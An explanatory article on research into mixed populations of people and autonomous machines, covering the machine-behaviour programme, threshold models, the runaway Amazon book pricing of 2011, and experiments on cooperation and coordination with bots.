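# Hybrid human-machine social systems: studying people and autonomous agents as one population

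## What is a hybrid human-machine social system, and who studies it?

A hybrid human-machine social system, or mixed population, consists of several people and several autonomous machines whose actions affect one another. Examples include a stock market where trading programs and human investors deal with each other, and a discussion forum where automated accounts post among people. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists, sociologists, economists and animal behaviour researchers have built a research programme around such systems. They treat the people and machines as one population and study how it behaves as a whole. In this field, an agent is any person or machine that chooses actions, and a bot is a machine agent that exists only as software and often follows simple rules.

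Online auctions are an everyday example. Many amateur bidders raise their offers a little at a time, whenever somebody outbids them. Other bidders use a sniping program, which bids in the last moments, when the amateurs have little time to respond. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, attribute the success of sniping mainly to the amateurs' incremental bidding. Their review cites research in which first-time bidders who lost to a sniper became less likely to return to another auction, and other research that found little or no gain for buyers who used the programs. Every sniping program follows its owner's instructions, yet the marketplace loses bidders. That loss is an emergent outcome, a pattern of the whole group that is not a sum or average of its members' separate behaviour, so inspecting the code of one sniping program would not reveal it.

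### Which machines count

The machines that Tsvetkova and colleagues study must be multiple, autonomous and social. They call a machine social if its behaviour both influences and responds to the behaviour of other actors. The definition requires no minimum level of intelligence, so a script of a few if-then rules qualifies if it acts on its own among people, as does a robot or a program built on a large language model. The definition excludes one person consulting one chatbot, because two parties do not make a network.

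The review leaves out several related cases, including "cyborgs" (bots that people assist, and people whom bots assist), coordinated networks of bot accounts, recommender systems and other programs that work as background infrastructure, and mixed traffic of driverless and ordinary cars. The stated reason, that others have discussed these systems at length, is one of convenience. A recommender system that learns from clicks influences its users and responds to them, so it meets the review's own test for a social machine. The excluded cases are also hard to separate from the included ones in practice. The review acknowledges that detection methods on Twitter cannot cleanly distinguish autonomous bots from cyborgs, hacked accounts and botnets, and it attributes part of the bots' influence there to their effect on the platform's recommendation system. It also uses traffic with autonomous vehicles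 as an example of a coordination problem.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) use a broader definition in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. They count recommender systems and decision-support systems as artificial agents, along with conversational agents and autonomous systems, because people respond to their outputs. Taha Yasseri co-wrote both texts, so the two definitions hardly represent rival schools. The broader definition covers far more of daily life, but it no longer requires machines to interact with each other, and researchers can't learn what happens when machines interact by studying one recommender and its users.

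Researchers who study mixed populations look at composition (the share and kinds of machines) and disclosure. A machine is covert if it passes as a person or goes undisclosed, and overt if it is labeled. In their review, Tsvetkova and colleagues write that machines of either sort tend to be more predictable, faster and more persistent than people, and slower to adapt. They group the results into first-order differences in how machines act, second-order differences in interactions with and among machines, and third-order differences in how people then treat one another.

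### How the programme came about

The idea of studying people and technology together is older than the current programme. Yasseri and colleagues trace one root to research on sociotechnical systems from the 1950s, which explained the results of work by how social and technical processes were organised together. In 1969 Herbert Simon asked in *The Sciences of the Artificial* whether there could be a science of artificial objects and phenomena alongside the science of natural ones. Actor-network theory, which the sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop from the 1980s, describes both people and objects as participants in the networks that make up social life. Tsvetkova and colleagues also assume that humans and machines form a single system, and they emphasise the number, independence and variety of the machines.

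In the 1990s, experiments by Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers even though they knew they were dealing with machines. This research became known as "computers are social actors". Later experiments, however, found that people react less emotionally to machines than to other people and cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine. Researchers call this reduced cooperation the machine penalty. Much of this work studied one person using one system, so it did not show how these reactions would affect a larger group.

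Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the MIT Media Lab, told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he had wondered why his friend Iain Couzin, who studies animal behaviour, was not studying online bots, and why only computer scientists studied algorithms. With Couzin and 21 others, he published a manifesto in *Nature*. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed studying intelligent machines as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". The field it named, machine behaviour, is the empirical study of what intelligent machines do in their environments, as ethology studies animals.

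They complained that the people who build machines were also nearly the only ones who studied them, and that builders mostly check whether a machine performs its intended task. In a separate *Nautilus* essay, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian compared this to a world in which only physiologists studied human behaviour, including the stock market. They argued that reading the source code would not be enough, because companies keep much of it secret, trained models are hard to interpret even for their makers, and some behaviour appears only when a program interacts with the world and other programs. The essay presents the new field as one that can do without a machine's internal workings, whereas the *Nature* paper makes them part of the explanation.

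Milena Tsvetkova, a sociologist at the London School of Economics (LSE), says in LSE's *How can we understand AI?* that her interest began with a 2017 study of Wikipedia maintenance bots. The bots had undone each other's edits for years, although nobody had designed them to interact. The 2024 review, published as *A new sociology of humans and machines*, shifts the emphasis from the machines to the group. The field it describes studies how interactions among people and machines produce group and societal outcomes. The review sorts the evidence into competition, coordination, cooperation, contagion (the spread of information and behaviour) and collective decision-making. Because it is a narrative review that selects examples to illustrate the idea, it can show that an effect occurs but not how often.

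### Four questions at three scales

The main analytical tool of "Machine behaviour" comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, who separated four questions about any piece of animal behaviour. Birdsong shows the difference:

- **Mechanism:** what in the bird and its surroundings produces the song now?
- **Development:** how did this bird acquire the song, for instance by imitating others?
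- **Function:** what does singing contribute to survival and reproduction, so that the behaviour persists?
- **Evolution:** what ancestral history gave the song its present form?

Mechanism and development explain how an animal comes to behave as it does, while function and evolution explain why the behaviour exists. Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same behaviour. For example, a bird sings as it does because it learned to and because its ancestors passed on the ability to learn.

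Rahwan and colleagues apply the questions to machines with some changes. A machine's behaviour has a function if it serves somebody, such as a company that earns money from it, and successful behaviour spreads because developers copy it. Behaviour evolves as developers reuse code and inherit design traditions, while laws and patents limit copying. Researchers can ask each question at three scales: the individual machine, a collective of machines, and the hybrid group of machines and people. The table applies the questions at each scale to an invented example, a program that learns by trial and error to trade one company's shares.

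| | The program alone | Among other trading programs | In a market with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | Which price movements make it buy or sell? | Does its sale trigger sales by other programs before any person can react? | Which human orders does it respond to, and how do people respond to its trades? |
| **Development** | Which short-term tactics did it learn from its own profits and losses? | Do programs that learn in the same market adapt to one another? | Which habits of human traders did it pick up from past records? |
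| **Function** | Does the behaviour make money for the firm that runs it? | Does it still pay once rivals have copied it? | Does the profit come from correcting wrong prices or from the mistakes of amateurs? |
| **Evolution** | Which older code and data did its developers reuse? | Has shared code made competing programs alike? | Which exchange rules and patents helped or hindered the strategy's spread? |

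Rahwan and colleagues give trading examples for three of the rows. Early programs bought and sold on simple rules. A learning program can pick up peculiar short-term strategies from the market's response to its own trades. Profitable strategies spread when developers change employers or when rivals reverse-engineer them. The evolution row applies their general account to a case they do not discuss. Testing a program against recorded prices belongs almost entirely in the left-hand column, because recorded prices do not change in response to the program's trades. A flash crash, in which prices collapse within minutes, belongs in the other two columns.

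Andrew Berry, who lectures on evolutionary biology at Harvard, told Gizmodo that the biological parallel is "bereft of meaning". Genes pass from parents to offspring, so close relatives resemble each other, but technology can spread regardless of ancestry. When YouTube changes its recommendation algorithm, for example, every copy changes at once. Berry would rather study machines through the history of science and technology. Rahwan and colleagues had already acknowledged the difference, noting that one software update can spread a new behaviour to millions of cars. This does not fully answer the criticism, because ancestry explains less about a program when its developers can borrow from anywhere. But the criticism affects only the bottom row of the grid. Explaining mechanism and development requires no theory of inheritance, and explaining function requires only that firms keep what is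 profitable.

Carrigan (2019) made a different complaint, about method. In *The birth of machinology*, he observed that the paper leaves no room for interpreting what machines and their actions mean to the people who deal with them. He also thought that it treated research on human-computer interaction as a separate endeavour. The methods that the paper calls central are randomised experiments, observational inference and descriptive statistics, which supports his first point. The 2026 chapter by Yasseri and colleagues partly addresses these criticisms. It counts human-computer interaction among the programme's foundations, includes field and case studies, and distinguishes a machine's observable behaviour from the intentions that people attribute to it.

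### The basic games and the language-model agent

Many experiments on mixed populations use a few simple games, because in a game the experimenter knows exactly what each choice is worth.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player earns none. A player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate.

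The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. If everybody contributes everything, each player ends with 20 coins. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 25, because each coin put in the pot returns only half a coin to its giver. Both games are social dilemmas, meaning that each agent gains by not contributing, though all are better off if all contribute.

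A coordination game poses another kind of problem, in which each player does best by fitting their choice to the others' choices. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and neither side is better in itself. In some versions the players have to choose differently, as when each member of a network must pick a colour that none of their neighbours has.

A language-model agent is a machine agent whose decisions come from a large language model that can use tools or send messages. A surrounding program describes the situation to the model in text, carries out the action named in the model's reply, and adds the result to the next description. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts chatbots built on such models with older rule-based systems, which follow a fixed script. The contrast matters for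 the evidence because the 2024 review found that most machines in the systems it covered were relatively simple and few used sophisticated machine learning.

### Neighbouring programmes

Other programmes also study people and AI together, and they differ most usefully in what they take as their unit.

Research on hybrid intelligence studies combinations of human and artificial capabilities that work toward a goal, such as a clinician and an algorithm diagnosing cancer together. A combination succeeds if it does better than its parts, but this measure can miss effects on the people involved. On the citizen-science platform Zooniverse, Tsvetkova and colleagues report, volunteers and a classifier together found candidate supernovae more effectively than either did alone, but the arrangement made volunteers less likely to stay. A study of the mixed population has to count those departures as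 part of the result, especially since an AI may get worse with fewer volunteers to learn from.

Research on human-AI coevolution uses a feedback loop as its unit of analysis. People's choices become training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices become new training data. A single recommender system and its users can form such a loop, so this research covers the kind of case that the 2024 review excluded.

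The "social physics" of Han and colleagues, among whom is Rahwan, studies a co-evolving population and describes it mathematically. One of its standard tools is the replicator equation,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),

where xᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy i, fᵢ is the payoff of that strategy and f̄ is the average payoff. A strategy spreads as long as it earns more than the average. With such equations modellers can insert a few machines that always cooperate and calculate whether cooperation takes hold among the adaptive agents around them. In some models a small fraction of such machines is enough, though the result depends on how strongly agents favour the better-paid strategies. The agenda also covers machine-made culture, language, delegation to AI, the different ways in which humans and AI systems form judgements, and the contest between AI developers and regulators.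 The price of the mathematics is simplification, and Han and colleagues say themselves that existing models struggle with the variety of real people and machines.

Researchers in cooperative AI start with the individual agent and its interactions with others. They study which abilities help agents, human or artificial, reach outcomes they all prefer when their interests partly conflict. For example, two pricing programs that learn to keep prices high are cooperating well with each other, but their customers pay more. A study of the mixed population includes those customers, so the effect on them counts in judging whether the cooperation is desirable.

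### Actors and their owners

One objection to calling software an actor is that the word hides the people behind it. Anne Washington, a professor of data policy at New York University, told Gizmodo that a machine is not "a found object". She wants researchers to ask who made it, who bought it and under what conditions it became a product. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) makes a similar case from political theory. On a mechanistic view of agency, an AI system may count as an agent but not a moral one, so the label doesn't help establish who is responsible for a harm. On a volitional view, which ties agency to a will, the system is not an agent at all. The paper recommends treating AI as the outcome of a political process, so that people can question the legitimacy and correctness of the decisions behind it.

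Rahwan and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2019, writing that studying machine behaviour does not imply that algorithms have independent agency or bear moral responsibility. If a dog bites a passer-by, the owner is held responsible, but studying dogs still helps predict bites. Calling something an actor in this sense means that its behaviour can be observed, and implies nothing about blame. This fits the prevailing view in law and philosophy that AI systems are not moral agents. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) summarises and shares that view, on the grounds that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and argues that calling AI systems actors helps accountability, because each system has identifiable algorithms, training data and settings of use. People can therefore regulate or contest it as a distinct entity without granting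 it legal personhood.

The dog is an imperfect comparison, however. Discussing an earlier version of the analogy, an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that dogs have dispositions that precede human intervention. The makers of a machine cannot appeal to such dispositions, which suggests that they should share the responsibility that the analogy gives to the owner. A greater difficulty is that a machine may have no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep operating after their owner has died, or whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks.

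The objection also affects research in a way the 2019 reply does not address. Han and colleagues note that existing models typically treat artificial agents as independent, although many may belong to one company or serve one interest group. A researcher who records what each bot does but not who runs it can mistake one owner's campaign for the independent behavior of many bots. Researchers can check who runs a bot on Wikipedia, which registers and labels its bots, but it is seldom clear who controls covert accounts on social media.

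Even complete records would leave one part of the auction unexplained. The owner of each sniping program can answer for its bids, but no single owner drove the newcomers away. They left because many programs and their users had together changed the marketplace.

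## Why can the behaviour of a mixed group not be predicted from its members?

How people and machines respond to one another can determine what a mixed group does, but a description of how each member behaves alone leaves those responses out. A small change in them can reverse the result. Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three ways machines can cause such a change: by acting differently from people (first order), through interactions with and among machines (second order), and by altering how people treat one another (third order).

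A first-order difference is clearest when the machines are covert, because people who are unaware of them behave as usual and the outcome still changes. A third-order difference can appear even between two people. For example, someone who suspects that a forum contains bots may distrust a human stranger there. The effect can also be positive. In research cited by Yasseri and colleagues, socially expressive robots improved conversation among the people on their team.

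### One bot among a hundred people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modelled choices that depend on how many others have already made them. His main example is a riot, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, the adoption of new inventions and leaving a boring lecture. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if nobody else has, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

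Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming the first riot on a crowd of radicals and the second on a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

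*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for everybody to join. For every number L from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. The altered crowd fails at L = 1 because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower. A survey that reported the average threshold would not reveal that gap.

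These crowds contain only people, so the following example adds a machine to illustrate the three orders. It is invented and is not evidence about real crowds. Suppose the 100 people are members of an online forum deciding whether to sign a petition. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, so without help the petition gets one signature.

A covert bot that always signs changes the outcome. Its signature and that of the person with threshold 0 make two, which is enough for both people with threshold 2 to sign. That makes four signatures, and the rest of the forum then signs in turn. The people have the same thresholds and follow the same rules as before, so the outcome differs because the bot signs unconditionally.

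If people recognise the bot and ignore its signature, they again count one signature, and only one person signs. The bot acts as it did before, so this second-order difference comes entirely from how people respond to it.

For a third-order difference, take the original group with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which everybody signed without a bot. Now suppose people have heard rumours of bots on the forum but can't tell which accounts are machines, so they count every signature as half. The person with threshold 1 counts only half a signature and doesn't sign. The chain stops at one signature, and it would stop there even if the forum contained no bots. Any discount, however small, would have the same effect, because each person has exactly as many predecessors as they need.

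Granovetter used the same kind of weighting in the opposite direction, to represent friendship. In his example, 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a bystander will join if at least 50% of the crowd appears to be rioting. The bystander has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting. If each friend counts double, the bystander perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

The petition also shows why one-to-one tests can mislead. If a researcher tested each member of the altered group alone with the covert bot, the person with threshold 0 would sign, as they would have anyway, and the other 99 would not, because each needs at least two signatures. The researcher would conclude that the bot influences nobody, but in the whole group it leads 99 people to sign. The bot could even withdraw its signature once the two people with threshold 2 had signed, and the rest would still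 sign.

The result depends on what people are counting. If they respond to the percentage of the whole forum that has signed, the bot and the first person make two signatures out of 101, just under 2%. The people waiting for 2% do not sign, and the covert bot achieves nothing. A prediction therefore needs the exact rule by which people respond, not just a rough idea of how willing they are.

### Two programs and a book about flies

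Second-order differences also arise between machines, as they did on Amazon in 2011. Used copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book by Peter Lawrence, started at $35.54. Two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had been looking for a copy of a book about flies on Amazon. He followed the prices and explained them in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each setting their price from the other's. Profnath repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which kept it slightly cheaper, while bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's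 copy if an order came in, which would explain its higher price.

Published figures support these multipliers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives them as 99.83% and 127%, and Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen's more precise figure for bordeebook. Dividing the higher of the two prices Gawker reported by the lower also gives 1.270589.

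Call bordeebook's price p. Profnath responds with 0.9983p, and bordeebook then multiplies that by 1.270589. Its new price is

0.9983 × 1.270589 × p ≈ 1.2684p,

so each round raises the price by about 27%. After n rounds a starting price p₀ has become p₀ × 1.2684ⁿ. A book that starts at $100 reaches the peak of $23,698,655.93 in about 52 rounds. The rule also fits the prices that people saw on the site. Starting from $2,198,177.95, ten rounds give about $23.7 million, which matches the peak that The Scholarly Kitchen dates to 18 April. Profnath then noticed and lowered its price.

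For any two multipliers a and b, the price grows without limit if their product ab is greater than 1, stays the same if ab equals 1, and shrinks toward zero if ab is less than 1, so the outcome depends on both multipliers. If profnath had undercut its competitor by 22% instead of 0.17%, the product would have been about 0.99, and prices would have fallen slowly even though bordeebook's program was the same.

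Each program would have looked sensible in a test against a seller with a fixed price. Bordeebook's program would have set its price at $44.47 and kept it there if its competitor always charged $35, and profnath's would have set its price at $39.93 if its competitor always charged $40. The price could run away only because each program responded to the other, neither had an upper limit, and no person looked at the listing for weeks. People therefore affected the outcome mainly by not intervening. Market crashes can involve the same kind of mutual response, with many more traders and real losses.

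### When a few bots tip a convention

The petition and the book concern single episodes. Covert machines can also affect which of two conventions a population settles on, and a short formula gives the size of this effect.

Suppose people choose between two messaging apps, A and B, each of which reaches only its own users. Reaching somebody on A is worth 7 points, and reaching somebody on B is worth 3. If a share x of the population uses A, then A is worth 7x on average and B is worth 3(1 − x). A becomes the better choice once x passes the tipping share x* = 0.3. Below x*, people drift to B, even though everybody would be better off if they all used A. Above it, they drift to A.

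Now let a share z of the population consist of covert bots that always use A. If y is the share of the people who use A, the total share using A is z + (1 − z)y. Setting this equal to x* and solving for y gives the share of people needed to tip the population:

y = (x* − z) / (1 − z).

With x* = 0.3 and z = 0.1, the required share of people using A is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. In a population of 100 with ten bots that always use A, 20 of the 90 people have to use A before the rest find it worthwhile, compared with 30 in an all-human population of 100. Once z reaches x*, A is worthwhile even if no people use it yet. Bots that always use B instead raise the required share to x*/(1 − z), or about 0.33 in this example.

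The other two orders change the result again. If people recognise the bots and ignore them, only the 90 people count, and 30% of them, or 27, must use A. If people cannot identify the bots and count every apparent user of A as half a user, A needs 60 apparent users to count as 30, so 50 people must use it in addition to the 10 bots.

| Population of 100 | People who must use A | Share of all people |
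|---|---|---|
| No bots | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Ten covert bots, unsuspected | 20 of 90 | 22% |
| Ten bots, recognised and ignored | 27 of 90 | 30% |
| Ten bots, every user of A counted as half | 50 of 90 | 56% |

A covert campaign can therefore backfire. In this example, if suspicion leads people to discount what they see by more than about 19%, A needs a larger share of the people than it would without bots. An estimate based only on the bots' behaviour would then get the direction of the effect wrong.

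The formula assumes that everybody has the same tipping share and can see the whole population, and that the bots persist indefinitely. Real networks are less uniform. In the models that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, bots have more influence when they are connected to central actors. Weakly persuasive bots can also spread a message further than pushy ones, because they do not drive away their followers. Groups can also tip without machines, and Yasseri and colleagues cite research in which committed minorities of people changed a group's conventions. Software makes such a minority easier to assemble, since a bot can repeat one choice indefinitely.

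### What "emergent" can mean

Researchers often call outcomes like these emergent, but the word has weaker and stronger meanings. So far in this section, it has meant only that the whole is not a sum or average of its parts. It can also mean that the group's behaviour is hard to work out in practice, because the calculation is difficult or nobody has the necessary facts. The strongest meaning, which philosophers call strong emergence, is that nobody could deduce the behaviour even in principle, however much they knew about the members and their interactions.

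The examples show that a group's behaviour need not be the sum of its members' individual behaviour. A hundred separate tests of the petition bot would find no influence, and two programs that each set a sensible price against a fixed competitor produced an absurd price together.

These examples also show how prediction can fail in practice. Forecasting the price of the book required no advanced mathematics, but it did require both multipliers, and each seller had chosen only one. Crowds are hard to predict because thresholds are hard to measure and small errors in them matter. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to roughly 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Above that point, it jumps to nearly 100. He found no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, although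 the mathematics is simple.

Chance in who turns up has a similar effect. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99% is equally common, about half of them end with one rioter or none, because nobody is willing to start or nobody is willing to be second. In an extension of Granovetter's calculation that counts thresholds as numbers of people, adding one covert bot that always acts lowers the chance of such an early failure to about 23%. An observer who knew everything about the population and the bot could calculate these odds, but could not predict what the next crowd would do without knowing who was in it.

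Outcomes are harder to calculate when some people in the crowd are friends. Granovetter's group repeatedly tried to derive the range of outcomes, but the algebra became unmanageable, so they used computer simulations instead. In the simulations, friendship ties usually prevented the full riot among people with thresholds 0 to 99, and in most of the versions tested, the most common result was a single rioter. The altered crowd, which had stopped at one rioter without friendships, rarely went beyond five or ten.

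This fragility comes partly from Granovetter's assumption that people never make mistakes and act as soon as the crowd reaches their threshold, never earlier. Macy and Evtushenko repeated the bell-curve case with samples of 100 people. With error-free decisions, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people made occasional errors, at an average rate of about 3%, participation approached 100% and the differences between groups almost disappeared within 25 steps. Somebody who joins too early can keep the chain going where a gap in the thresholds would have stopped it. Groups of ten remained hard to predict because they have larger gaps and fewer chances for a helpful error.

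The result is relevant to mixed populations because Tsvetkova and colleagues describe machines as more precise and predictable than people. Replacing people with machines might therefore make a group's behaviour harder to predict, even though the individual members would be easier to predict. This inference comes from a model of people and would need testing with real machines.

In all of these examples, the group's behaviour can be deduced in principle. The petition's outcome follows from the list of thresholds and the rule for counting signatures, and the book's price follows from two multipliers and a starting price. Even where the algebra failed, Granovetter's group could obtain the outcome for any given network by applying the rules one step at a time.

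The 2024 review is inconsistent on this point. Its abstract states that collective outcomes "cannot be deduced from either human or machine behavior alone", but its introduction uses the weaker phrase "cannot be necessarily deduced". The examples support the stronger wording if "alone" means that a prediction must include the people, the machines and their effects on each other. They do not support the idea that the outcome would still be undetermined given a complete account of all three. Han and colleagues make the more defensible claim that the effects of AI on a whole social system are difficult to anticipate.

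How well a group's behaviour can be predicted from its members also depends on what the description of each member includes. A threshold is a fact about how one person responds to others. Somebody who knew every person's threshold, and whom each person could see, could work out the petition's outcome from these facts about individuals, but knowing only how each person behaved when alone would not be enough. Granovetter claims that preferences and beliefs are necessary for explaining what a group does but usually insufficient without a model of how they combine.

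Real people and learning machines change their rules with experience, which his model leaves out. For example, rumours of bots can make people discount every signature. A forecast then also needs a rule for how responses change, which researchers seldom know. Nobody can summarise a large trained model as briefly as Bordeebook's program, which reduces to one multiplier. These are strong reasons to expect poor forecasts, but they are still problems of missing knowledge and difficult calculation.

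Using the word "emergent" loosely can also lead people to blame the wider system for a fault in one model. Yasseri and colleagues call bias an emergent property of human-machine systems rather than a defect of individual models. Some bias does develop through use, for example when an organisation's decisions become the training data for its next model. But the same chapter cites work in which the make-up of a dataset and a model's performance led to large disparities between demographic groups. Testing that model alone could reveal such disparities, so the developer can't attribute them to the wider system. The fly book's price was different, because testing either program against a fixed price would have revealed no fault.

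If outcomes follow from the rules of interaction, researchers can predict them better by measuring those rules in groups that differ in one respect at a time. Tsvetkova and colleagues recommend comparing human-only, machine-only and mixed networks, and known bots with covert ones. The difference between a human-only group and one with unsuspected bots shows the first-order effect of the bots behaving differently from people. Disclosing the same bots adds the effect of people responding differently to them, often by cooperating less in laboratory games. An experimenter could isolate the effect of suspicion by telling an all-human group that some members may be bots.

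## What happens in experiments when machines join groups of people?

Researchers can separate the effects of what machines do from the effects of people knowing about them by comparing human-only groups with mixed ones, and hidden machines with disclosed ones. Machine-only groups help explain why a mixed group does badly. If the machines also do badly among themselves, they may simply be poor players, but if they do well, the problem comes from combining them with people.

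A fair comparison of groups with and without bots leaves out the bots' own contributions. If 20 people each put 5 coins into a common pot and four bots each put in 10, the average contribution is 5.83 coins, against 5 without the bots, although nobody has become more generous. Because people in a group influence one another, each group also counts as only one observation. An experiment with a thousand participants may therefore have only eight observations in each condition.

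### Who the partner is, and who people think it is

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) varied whether people's partners were humans or bots separately from what people believed about them. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, 350 with another person and 348 with a bot. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest. The bots ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

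Across both true and false descriptions of their partners, people cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with humans. The bots did better mainly because cooperation between people declined over the rounds, while cooperation with the bots held steady. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. Disclosure lowered cooperation with the bots by about ten percentage points, which cancelled their advantage. Bots correctly identified as bots did worse than people correctly identified as people, and caught up only late in the game, after cooperation between people had fallen.

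An experiment with only honest descriptions or only covert bots would have mixed up the algorithm's skill with people's attitude to machines. Readers might have blamed the algorithm if they had seen only the results with honest descriptions, where the bots did slightly worse than people. Covert bots did better than people, so readers who saw only those results might have recommended the bots for services where a bot has to identify itself.

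In the first round, people cooperated about as often with supposed bots as with supposed humans, and the small difference was not statistically significant. By the second and third rounds, they cooperated clearly less often with supposed bots, whatever the partner had done so far, so the same cooperative move earned less cooperation in return if people thought a machine had made it.

People's reluctance also changed the bots. S++ keeps an aspiration level, which is the payoff the program will settle for. The level starts at 3 points, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and falls when the partner defects. As it falls, the program becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The level fell furthest in games where people knew they were playing a bot. A learning machine that meets the machine penalty often enough may become less cooperative.

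As a remedy, the experimenters told 190 people that their partner was a bot and that the data suggested people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These people behaved much like those who had not received this advice.

Later work also finds a penalty, but its size varies. Yasseri and colleagues call it a recurrent finding and cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, which compares how people respond to artificial agents and to other people. They also cite Makovi and colleagues (2025), whose experiments showed that rewards and punishments can reduce the bias against partners whom people assume to be machines. Rewards and punishments may therefore help even though advice did not. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, people also treat a machine more generously if it is more human-like or if their generosity benefits another person. But small groups are more likely than individuals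 to compete with robots and bully them, so experiments on pairs may understate the penalty in groups. The ten-point estimate comes from one algorithm in one game, and it predates agents built on language models.

### Why a little noise helped people coordinate

Experiments with pairs cannot show whether a few machines change how a whole network behaves. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied networks with 20 positions. Each player chose orange, green or purple and could see only their own colour and those of their neighbours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour, and won a bonus if it succeeded.

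The study included 4,000 people and 230 networks. People filled all 20 positions in 30 of the networks. In the others, 17 people played and the experimenters controlled three positions, in most cases using bots. Some bots always picked the colour that caused the fewest conflicts with their neighbours, while others chose at random 10% or 30% of the time and otherwise followed the same rule. The experimenters placed the bots in central, peripheral or random positions. The study's supplementary information reports 20 sessions for each of the nine combinations of randomness and placement.

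About two-thirds of the human-only groups solved the problem in time, and the rest got stuck. Shirado and Christakis report that the median solution time fell by 55.6% when bots in central positions chose at random 10% of the time. Northwestern University's news item *Bad bots do good* gives the medians as 232 seconds without bots and 103 seconds with them. Groups whose bots never chose at random, or did so 30% of the time, did no better than human-only groups. Groups with the 10% bots did as well as groups in which the experimenters had fixed the colours of three positions to match a valid solution.

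A small example shows how a random choice can help. Ann and Ben are neighbours and both are orange. Ann's other neighbours are Cleo, who is green, and Dan, who is purple. If Ann turns green she clashes with Cleo, and if she turns purple she clashes with Dan, so she can't reduce the number of conflicts by changing colour. Ben is in the same position with his own neighbours. Cleo could turn purple without clashing with anybody, which would free green for Ann, but she has no conflict and so no reason to change. If Cleo is replaced by a bot that sometimes chooses its colour at random, the bot will sooner or later turn purple, and Ann can then turn green.

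Noise helps people find solutions, but too much of it also undoes them. If three bots choose at the same moment, the chance that at least one of them chooses at random is 27% with 10% noise and 66% with 30% noise. At 30%, the people near the bots have little time to settle into a solution before another bot disturbs it.

The bots also reduced conflicts between people who had no direct contact with them, and Tsvetkova and colleagues report that the benefit held when participants knew they were dealing with machines. Disclosure did no serious damage here, perhaps because nobody gains by exploiting a partner in a colouring game. But the 55.6% improvement comes from one of nine combinations of noise and position, tested in 20 networks, so it is weak evidence for how much noise or which positions would suit another task.

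### Bots that play like people

In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) tested bots that copied how people play. The game placed 30 players on a network in three teams of ten. Players swapped places with neighbours from other teams to try to gather their own team into one connected cluster. A player earned 5 points when their team's largest cluster reached six, 7 more when it reached nine, and 4 for each other team that reached nine, for a maximum of 20.

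Thirty volunteers played four games without bots. The experimenters then divided them into two sets of 15 and, without telling anyone, filled the other 15 places in each game with bots. They had fitted the bots' decision rule to people's choices in an earlier version of the game. The human-only groups earned the maximum in all four games, but the mixed groups earned less on average over nine games. Bots playing alone in 100 simulated games also did better than the mixed groups, so a mixed group's performance was not simply the average of its members' abilities.

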